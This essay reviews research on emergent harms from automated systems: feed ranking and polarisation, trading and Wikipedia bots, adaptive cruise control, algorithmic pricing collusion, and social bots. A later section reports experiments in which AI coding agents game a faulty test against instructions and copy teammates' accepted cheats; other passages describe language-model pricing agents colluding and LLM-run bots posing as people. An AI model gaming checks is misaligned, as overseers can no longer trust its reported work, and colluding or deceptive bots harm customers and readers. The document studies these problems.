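*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of Twitter's ranked feed that did not need the company's cooperation. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets, so that participants didn't know which feed a tweet came from, and asked them about each tweet.

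The tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and its political tweets left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the ranked feed. The researchers had expected ranking to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform would want users to come back.

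People wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but the reduction in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so a platform that gave people what they asked for might show them a more one-sided feed.

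These are the clearest results on what Twitter's ranking promoted at the time. They are weaker evidence about polarisation, because people answered immediately after reading each tweet. Someone who felt worse about Republicans after reading about one of them may not have felt that way a few hours later.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested whether the feeling lasts a little longer by changing the feeds of 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder each feed as it loaded. The extension changed nothing for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile political posts further down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Comparison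 groups kept their usual feeds.

A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four. Before the changes, these posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated their opponents 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and people who had seen more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first is compatible with anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The changes also had no significant effect on how often people visited, liked or reposted.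 A drop in such activity was the kind of loss that had made Facebook's managers reluctant to act.

Piccardi and colleagues say the changes equal about three years of the national rise in affective polarisation. That comparison can mislead because the national rise has lasted for decades, while nobody checked whether the experiment's effect lasted beyond the following day. A week of reading a more pleasant feed is unlikely to have undone three years of that rise.

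The experiment shows that hostile posts can make people dislike their opponents more. It doesn't directly show that X's ranking has this effect, because the researchers changed the order of the posts themselves. Moving almost all the hostile posts out of sight warmed people's feelings toward their opponents by about two degrees. X's ranking is probably responsible for only some of those posts, because people also follow accounts that write them. Switching off X's ranking for a week should have a smaller effect, and a study would need many more participants to detect it.

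### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and paid them to stay on it. Some had previously used the other feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching ranking on as well as off.

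People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative in their views on current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions about policy and current news moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching ranking off had no comparable effect, even though about three times as many people were in that comparison. Neither change significantly affected affective polarisation or which party people supported.

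Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because people followed new accounts. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. It made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts only 3% more common. Some people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they went back to the chronological feed. At the end of the study, the researchers found that a chronological feed would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had spent the summer on the ranked feed than for those who had not.

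This offers another reason why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes. Their participants had used Facebook's ranked feed for years, and the chronological feed still showed posts from friends, pages and groups that they might have found through the ranked one. An experiment that only switches ranking off can therefore miss lasting effects of earlier exposure to it.

The explanation isn't certain. About three-quarters of participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, while the others had chosen the chronological one. People who make that choice may respond differently to a ranked feed. The result held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

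A shift towards conservative opinions is also different from polarisation. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. That could widen the parties' disagreement over policy, even though people's feelings about each other stayed the same.

### How the results fit together

The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Politics made up about 7% of the median Facebook feed in 2020, but about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. X therefore had more political posts to rank, and the two companies had chosen to promote different things. Facebook also restrained its ranking during the election, while X was not known to be doing anything similar in 2023.

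The researchers also measured different outcomes. Anger at a post can rise within seconds, and an opinion about a recent news event may change over a summer. General dislike of the other party is more settled, since most people have held it for years. A feed could make people angry today and affect their views on Ukraine by September without noticeably changing how they feel about Democrats or Republicans.

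All these experiments, like a company's own tests of a new ranking, compare people who live in the same society, so they can't detect an effect that reaches both groups equally. Such comparisons assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on other people's treatment, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Huszár and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment violated this assumption, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts by people with ranked ones. They expected this to make their estimates too low.

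In an imaginary country, people rate their political opponents at 40 degrees before any platform ranks its feed. A ranked feed lowers a person's rating by 1 degree through the posts it selects. But once nearly everyone has a ranked feed, politicians and publishers also write more attacks. These reach people through chronological feeds, television and conversation, and lower everyone's rating by another 6 degrees.

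| | Person has a chronological feed | Person has a ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else has a chronological feed | 40 | 39 |
| Everyone else has a ranked feed | 34 | 33 |

Introducing ranking takes a hypothetical country from 40 degrees to 33, a fall of 7. Some years later, researchers give a few thousand people a chronological feed. Those people report 34 degrees while everyone else reports 33, so the researchers correctly find an effect of 1 degree. Recruiting a million people would make that estimate more precise, but the experiment would still miss the other 6 degrees, because that effect is shared by both groups. The researchers would get the same result if there were no shared effect, so the experiment is not evidence that one exists.

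Political parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking had pushed them towards attacks, which is some reason to believe in a shared effect. But the history of polarisation suggests that ranked feeds can't be its main cause. In the United States, affective polarisation has been rising since the late 1970s, long before social media feeds existed. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest in the groups least likely to use the internet. Their later comparison of a dozen countries found no consistent trend in polarisation, although social media had spread through all of them. Rahwan's premise is therefore too strong if it means that Facebook's feed created today's polarisation. The feed may well have added to it, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

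### What Twitter and Facebook could have known early

If the political tilt in Twitter's ranking existed from the beginning, the company could have found it within months. It had set aside the comparison group in 2016, and the calculation required only a list of politicians and a count of who saw their tweets. But Huszár and colleagues used data from 2020 and released their results in October 2021.

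Outsiders can do something similar, if less precisely. Milli and colleagues took about two weeks to collect evidence that Twitter's ranking promoted anger. In a supplement to their 2023 preprint, they also reported that it had amplified Elon Musk's tweets far more than any other account's. Press reports that month alleged that Twitter had changed its code to do this, which Musk denied. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), researchers created accounts on X during the 2024 election campaign and had them follow a few moderately partisan politicians and news outlets. The recommendations soon filled with like-minded sources. Compared with politically balanced accounts, right-leaning accounts saw more of several conservative influencers, and left-leaning accounts saw less of Musk.

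Facebook's designers could have made such comparisons soon after each change to the ranking, and would have learned which posts the new ranking favoured. They could also have kept a small group of new users on a chronological feed from the day they joined and surveyed them every year. This would have avoided the problem of people continuing to follow accounts they found through ranking, and might have revealed slow changes in individuals' attitudes. Twitter already had a group of people who had never used the ranked feed, and could have asked them about their politics.

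Even this would not have revealed the effect on the whole country. Launching ranked feeds in some places well before others might have, but there would have been few places to compare, each with its own elections and scandals, and posts would have travelled between them. Facebook and Twitter instead launched their ranked feeds almost everywhere, so there is no comparable society without them. Researchers can date the first signs of the harm Rahwan had in mind and the public warnings about it, but they still can't give a date when anyone established its cause.

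## When automated systems react to one another

Problems that arise between machines are easier to study than those that arise between ranked feeds and their readers. Feeds and readers change each other slowly, and researchers have no second society for comparison, but they can put several machines together on a test track or in a simulation and watch what happens. The machines have to be tested together because each one may work exactly as its makers intended, in which case testing it alone will find nothing wrong.

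An early example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the two federal regulators that investigated, an investment firm had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts on a share index. The program sold faster when trading was busier, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. This made trading busier, so the first program sold even faster. The regulators published their account in less than five months, but economists still dispute how much the sale contributed to the crash.

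### Wikipedia's editing bots

Volunteers write bots to do chores on Wikipedia, such as repairing links and removing vandalism. These bots work openly, mostly from labelled accounts, unlike bots that pose as people on social media. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined all edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 to see how often bots undid one another's work. It counted reverts, in which an editor restores an earlier version of a page, because repeated reverts between people usually indicate a quarrel.

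Over the ten years, each bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times, while each human editor reverted other humans an average of 3 times. Reverts between bots came more slowly than those between people, were more often reciprocated, and sometimes continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots designed to be helpful could end up in lasting conflict, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. They acknowledged that bots edit far more than people do and that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts, so the higher average did not show that bots were more prone to reverting.

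The result surprised Geiger and Halfaker, who were both long-standing contributors to Wikipedia. Halfaker also worked for the foundation that runs it. For *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), they collected reverts between bots in seven language editions up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 on articles. Half of these came more than 62 days after the edit they undid, and in 94% of cases the other bot never responded. Geiger and Halfaker then read the edit histories, the discussions and volunteers' applications for permission to run the bots.

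One supposed fight involved Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States. Wikipedia forwards readers who type a variant of a title to the main article. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article by adding spaces around a dash, and a program called Xqbot updated a forwarding page to match. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the forwarding page, which restored the page's earlier version. By the usual measure, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. But the two bots were running the same code for the same purpose, so any disagreement was between the two human editors.

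Repairs like this one, and similar work on links between language editions, made up 95.8% of the reverts on articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% were real conflicts, and at most 4%. For the lower figure, they excluded routine work and counted a remaining revert only if it came within 180 days of the edit it undid and the same two bots had clashed more than once on that page.

In one intense conflict in July 2016, a bug caused CyberBot II to delete parts of references it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. The two bots reverted each other 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 times in all. Volunteers complained, and CyberBot II's developer quickly switched it off and fixed the bug. A milder conflict over how to write links lasted from April 2010 to October 2012, partly because one of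 the bots ran only every month or two. In every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, volunteers had already found and settled the problem.

The 0.5% figure may be too low for the years that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. Geiger and Halfaker's data include 2013, when a new central database made millions of old links unnecessary and bots removed them with the community's approval. One bot made 146,614 such removals from the English edition in 20 days. These removals increased the share of reverts that were routine. Geiger and Halfaker also classified edits mainly by the summaries that bots attach to them, and the faulty CyberBot II kept labelling its deletions as rescues.

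Their main correction is still convincing. Bots usually revert each other because something else has changed, such as an article's title, whereas people usually do it because they disagree. Tsvetkova and colleagues noticed that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained language links, and took this as a sign of poor coordination. Someone who relied on the count might have restricted the bots, and broken links would have piled up. An early warning system that counts events can therefore lead people to fix something that works if nobody checks what the events mean.

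### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control uses radar or other sensors to keep a car a set time behind the one in front. It went on sale in Japan in 1995, and early simulations suggested it could reduce congestion. In 2001 the traffic researchers Treiber and Helbing calculated that congestion would almost disappear if a fifth of cars had a suitable version.

The effect on traffic depends on how a line of such cars responds when the first one briefly slows down. The line is string unstable if each following car enlarges the speed change of the car ahead. Engineers measure this by the gain, which is the size of a car's speed change divided by that of the car in front. If every car has the same gain, then:

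speed change of the nth follower = speed change of the first car × gainⁿ

The line is string stable only if the gain does not exceed 1. If the first car slows by 6 mph and every follower has a gain of 1.1, the first follower slows by 6.6 mph, which its driver would hardly notice. The tenth follower slows by almost 16 mph, because 1.1¹⁰ is about 2.6. With a gain of 0.9, the tenth follower would slow by only about 2 mph.

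A gain above 1 often results from a late response. By the time a car begins to brake, it is already too close to the one in front, so it has to slow down more than that car did to open the gap again. Engineers commonly describe the system with this equation:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

T is the time gap that the system tries to keep, k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its distance, and k₂ sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. If k₁ and k₂ are both positive and there is no delay, a single car behind a steady leader always settles back to the right distance. A line of cars has to meet a stricter condition to be stable. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a general formula for this condition, which for this equation becomes k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥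 2. A system can therefore work well for a single car and still be unstable in a line.

Manufacturers keep their control software secret, so Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, inferred its behaviour from road tests. They drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers behind a car that changed speed on a schedule, covering more than 1,200 miles, then added a sensor delay to the equation and fitted it to each model. All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances. The fitted values put the left side of the condition above between 0.3 and 0.9, well short of the required 2.

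They then lined up seven cars of the same model behind a leader travelling at 50 mph, with the cruise control set to follow as closely as possible. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the drop in speed grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The last car slowed by about 25 mph, while the fitted equation had predicted only 21 mph. Its speed fell below the minimum for its cruise control, so the system switched off and left the driver in control.

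Gunter and colleagues cautioned that such systems might still be better than human drivers, whom they had not tested. In a Japanese experiment in 2008, 22 human drivers on a circular track also produced a stop-and-go wave, with nothing in their way. But *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reported that people drove more stably than commercial systems in track tests in Sweden and Hungary. For human drivers, 87.5% of the gain estimates were below 1, indicating stability, while the commercial systems were unstable. People on a test track may drive more attentively than commuters, so it remains uncertain how much worse these systems make ordinary traffic.

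Later trials confirmed the instability. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) reports an October 2019 test of ten cars of various makes, which found string instability. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues warned that wider use of such systems could waste energy and create new safety risks. In another trial, researchers drove seven cars almost 500 km on public roads and found that lines of more than three or four became too unstable. A longer time gap reduces how much each car amplifies the speed changes of the car ahead, but it takes up road space and tempts other drivers to cut in.

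Automated driving can also smooth traffic if engineers design it to. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment on a circular track in which one automated car dissolved a stop-and-go wave among 20 others. The wave came back when a person took over the car's speed. In November 2022 researchers put 100 specially equipped vehicles into motorway traffic in Nashville. Korbmacher and colleagues report that one of the controllers tested there improved the flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. They blame the instability of commercial systems on manufacturers who put a smooth, comfortable ride first.

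Vanderbilt University's *road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem* publicised the road-test finding in May 2019, before long lines of cars using adaptive cruise control were common. But the systems had been on sale for more than 20 years, researchers had studied the stability of lines of cars since the 1950s, and the engineers Milanés and Shladover had found a production system unstable in 2014. A manufacturer could have tested a line of eight of its own cars at any time. It had little reason to, because regulators treated adaptive cruise control as a comfort feature and set no legal requirements for it. Ciuffo and colleagues called for rules on string stability in 2021. Although the cause of the instability is well established, *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reported that current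 cars might not meet even a simpler standard.

### Pricing programs

Competition keeps prices down because each seller can gain customers by undercutting the others. Sellers in a cartel agree not to do this, and competition law mostly targets the agreement. If pricing programs reached high prices without an agreement, the harm to customers would be the same, but the authorities would find it harder to act.

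Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with a few sellers, each using a program that learned by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the profit each price leads to in each situation and increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. They consistently learned to set prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, and then prices gradually rose again.

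To see why this response keeps prices high, suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day at a high price and €60 a day at a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns €150 on the first day. If the rival then matches the cut and both stay at the low price for five days, the first station has gained €50 but lost €200 over those five days. A program that tries this a few times will raise its estimate of what the high price earns. It can do this without any concept of a rival or an agreement, and its owner may never know why the price stopped falling.

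Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, most of which occurred around that year. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, they used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations.

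Margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays, rose only at stations with a local competitor. In the 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues reported that in markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. This pattern is hard to explain if the software simply helped each station forecast demand, because a station that adopted it alone should then have benefited too.

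Calvano and colleagues first released their warning as a working paper in 2018, a year after the software had spread among German stations and two years before Assad's team reported its effects. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites earlier, more general concerns about pricing software, which the law scholars Ezrachi and Stucke published in 2016. If the German margins were the first sign, someone had warned of the problem before it appeared, which is rare among emergent problems. Some laboratory evidence also existed before the software spread among German stations. In 2008 the researchers Waltman and Kaymak reported simulations in which sellers using Q-learning generally learned to collude, though seldom fully.

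Economists have several objections to the simulations. Q-learning often needs long trial and error, during which a real shop would lose money, and a competitor might learn to exploit the program. The high prices may also result from poor learning rather than anything like a strategy. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that Q-learning programs competed harder when they experimented more thoroughly. A program that stops experimenting too soon may never discover that a lower price is more profitable. High prices alone would not count against this explanation, but in Calvano's simulations undercutting was followed by price cuts, which do count against it there.

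The German evidence has a different weakness, because the researchers inferred who used the software and could not see what it did. A simple program that instantly matched every price cut would also discourage undercutting, without learning anything. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, wrote cautiously in an article for competition lawyers that adoption "may have softened competition", which seems right. The evidence that widespread adoption raised margins is fairly strong, but nobody has shown that the stations' programs learned to do what Calvano's did.

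The objection about long training does not apply to language models, since a seller can tell one in plain words to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models compete in simulated markets, and prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions strongly affected how high prices went. They also found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that decided how much of several products to sell divided the market between them.

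These results come from a laboratory, so they are weak evidence of how often language models raise prices in real shops. The problem is also harder to diagnose because the wording of the instructions affects the prices. A regulator could test a model with one set of instructions and find vigorous competition, while a shop using slightly different wording got high prices without asking for them.

### AI agents that copy one another

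Teams of AI agents now write software, reading and building on one another's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to pass an automated check, spreads through such teams. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

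Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit them, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent would either submit code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent would, for example, write code that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test's input.

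Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid found that most of the difference came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without the sentence.

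Copying had a much larger effect once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Of the agents that saw this, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents may have taken the label as permission, or they may have learned from the record how to pass the test. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore mattered, but most agents copied the cheat even when permission had been withdrawn.

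An AI reviewer did not stop the cheating either. It correctly rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

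To track how cheating spread in a larger group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated. The spread depended heavily on the task, so Vaid's figures are a poor guide to how common such cheating is in ordinary work.

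The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

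A developer who tested the main model alone would have seen a cheating rate of 7% and might have thought it acceptable. Vaid recommends that evaluators also let agents see one another's graded work. Slightly earlier, Paglieri and colleagues had described the first sign of the problem, in a group of research agents where some reported a cheat to the others but could not stop it. Vaid's experiments suggest that the timing of such a report matters. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the shared record had no label, but 82% did if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that yet.

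## Automated accounts among people on social media

Geiger and Halfaker could look up the purpose of each Wikipedia bot, but many social bots pose as people, and their operators don't want anyone to find out. Researchers have argued for years about what harm these accounts do and whether many of the accounts they studied were bots at all.

### How a bot's post spreads

Someone who wants to draw readers to a website of invented political stories might register 50 accounts, or buy old ones that look established, and give each a name, a stolen photograph and a list of hobbies. The accounts follow one another so that each has some followers. He then connects them to a program that controls what they post. A simple program might post a link whenever the website publishes a story. A more elaborate one might send strangers' posts to a language model, instruct it to reply as an angry voter, and post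 the replies.

The program also picks its targets. One account might post the story and mention a well-known commentator so that she might share it with her 200,000 followers. The other 49 accounts repost it within seconds, so it already looks popular when she sees it. If she shares it, some of her followers may share it too, and the reposts may lead a ranking algorithm to show the story to people who follow none of these accounts. The story would then keep spreading even if the man switched off his bots.

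The person running the bots means to deceive people, so the bots themselves are not an emergent problem. But he can't control how readers and the ranking algorithm respond to the story the bots spread, and it may well get little attention. The harm depends largely on that response, so a count of bots would not measure it, even if researchers could count them reliably.

### The alarm after 2016

Shortly before the US presidential election of November 2016, Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara estimated that bots had posted 19% of the tweets about it. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) studied how bots might affect what people read. They collected 13.6 million tweets, posted between May 2016 and March 2017, that linked to articles from 120 websites with a record of publishing false or misleading news. In a random sample of the accounts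 that had shared these articles, they classed 6% as bots, and these bots had posted 31% of the tweets.

The likely bots were most common among accounts that shared an article in the first few seconds after it appeared. They also tended to mention users with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim about illegal votes. People reposted articles from likely bots as much as articles from other people, so they either couldn't tell the difference or didn't care.

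In March 2018, Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues reported in *Science* that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter because of people rather than bots. Bots had sped up both about equally. If bots doubled the reach of a true story from 1,000 people to 2,000, and of a false one from 6,000 to 12,000, the false story would gain 6,000 readers but still reach six times as many people as the true one.

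The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Vosoughi's team was explaining the gap between true and false news, while Shao's was explaining how unreliable articles become popular. Shao and colleagues added that the *Science* study covered only fact-checked stories and left out bots that reshared links first posted by people.

### Why bots are hard to count

All three teams identified bots with Botometer or its earlier version, BotOrNot. Researchers at Indiana University, including some of Shao's co-authors, developed the tool. Botometer collects up to 200 of an account's recent tweets and up to 100 that mention it. It uses these tweets and the account's profile to calculate more than 1,000 features, such as when the account posts and how many followers its contacts have. A machine learning model trained on tens of thousands of accounts labelled "human" or "bot" then turns the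 features into a score between 0 and 1.

To count bots, researchers have to choose a threshold score and treat every account above it as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found thresholds of 0.43 and 0.76 in well-known studies, while Shao and colleagues used 0.5. The developers had reported an area under the curve of 0.94, meaning a randomly chosen bot would score higher than a randomly chosen person 94% of the time. But the share of flagged accounts that are really bots also depends on how rare bots are, which that figure doesn't take into account.

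Suppose a researcher checks 100,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots, with a detector that correctly identifies 90% of bots and 90% of people.

| | Flagged as bots | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| People | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

The detector finds 4,500 bots and raises 9,500 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to people. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report that 14% of accounts were bots, nearly three times the true figure. If there were no bots, the researcher would still report 10%.

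Someone who knows the detector's error rates can correct the count:

share of bots = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected estimate here is (14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 5%, which is right. But the correction fails if the detector makes more mistakes about the accounts in question than about those used to test it. If it wrongly flags 20% of the people in this group, 23.5% of all accounts will be flagged, and a researcher who still assumes 10% will calculate that 17% are bots.

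Botometer's error rates varied widely between groups. In tests from May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, found that it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of a German news agency as bots. A year earlier it had flagged 47% of members of the US Congress on Twitter. By 2019 that figure had dropped to 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added the politicians' accounts to the training data.

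Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recorded Botometer's scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. They chose mostly easy cases, such as politicians and bots that openly described themselves as bots. They then weighted the results as if 15% of accounts were bots, a common estimate for Twitter. At a threshold of 0.76, 41% of flagged accounts belonged to people, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When the only people in the data were German politicians, 76% of flagged accounts were false alarms. Over the three months, 27% of one set of bots also crossed the threshold at least once, so a study's results could depend on the day researchers ran the tool.

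Keller and Klinger estimated that bots made up 9.9% of German political parties' Twitter followers during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the estimate in May 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to give them a very high bot score.

They also checked 121 accounts that a study of tweets about vaccines had counted as bots. They found no sign of automation in 116 of them, many of which belonged to doctors and scientists. At least two were in the study because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, and the appeal mentioned vaccinations. The other five used some automation, but none used it to spread claims against vaccines.

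These checks are strong evidence that the published counts were far too high, but they don't support Gallwitz and Kreil's conclusion that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties was zero. Finding none among 109 accounts is compatible with almost 3% of the flagged accounts being bots, which would be more than 7,000. A person inspecting accounts can also miss a bot that imitates people well. Gallwitz and Kreil also used a narrower definition of social bots than most, counting only those that pretend to be human in order to manipulate opinion.

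According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found one such case, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. The developers released a new version that performed better, although the critics thought several problems remained. The tool's website had also warned users against setting "some arbitrary threshold score". The warning is a fair defence of the tool, but Shao's team, which included some of its developers, had set a threshold of 0.5 because it maximised accuracy in the developers' own tests.

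Shao's 6% is therefore poor evidence of how many bots there were. The vaccine study used the same threshold and flagged 3.8% of accounts. Of the flagged accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could check, about 96% were run by people. Shao's comparisons between groups are more reliable. Botometer flagged 33% of the accounts that shared unreliable articles most actively, and a constant rate of false alarms wouldn't explain the difference between that and 6%. Shao and colleagues also tested whether Botometer tended to give very active people high scores, which might have explained the difference, and ruled it out. Automation probably helped to spread these articles, though nobody can say by how much.

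### Bots that use language models

Gallwitz and Kreil wrote in 2022 that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described 1,140 bots that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found the bots because the operator had mistakenly let them tweet ChatGPT's standard refusals, which begin by identifying ChatGPT as an AI language model.

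Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used it between October 2022 and April 2023. Most seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, and this network is named after one of them, fox8.news. All three sites copied their articles from real publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer then collected every account in their results that linked to any of the three.

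The fox8 bots used stolen selfies, followed one another and mixed original tweets with replies and reposts, mostly about cryptocurrency. Of 1,205 tweets that exposed them as bots, 81% were refusals to write something harmful. Ordinary requests would not have triggered a refusal, so this figure doesn't show that most of the bots' tweets were hostile. The average bot had only 74 followers, about 14 of whom were other fox8 bots. Yang and Menczer did not measure whether anyone believed the bots or installed the software.

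Botometer, which Menczer had helped to develop, recognised almost none of them. Yang and Menczer also tried OpenAI's own tool for detecting machine-written text. On a test set that was half fox8 bots and half people, it gave the bots' tweets higher scores on average, and they picked the threshold that best separated the two groups. With that threshold, the tool labelled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts as bots. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the tool gave high scores to phrases such as "thank you" and "amen". Real bots were rare in the random sample, so false alarms far outnumbered them, as in the example of 100,000 accounts.

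The network's shared links and mutual follows could also have exposed it, but Yang and Menczer doubted that a search for such patterns would find other bots. A more careful operator could filter out refusals with a simple keyword search. Researchers would also struggle to repeat the study, because Twitter had ended their free access to its data.

Over several months, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers checked every comment before it appeared, but did not tell readers that a machine had written it. The forum's moderators learned about the accounts from the researchers.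 *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft of the results, cites expert warnings that malicious actors could use such systems to manipulate public opinion.

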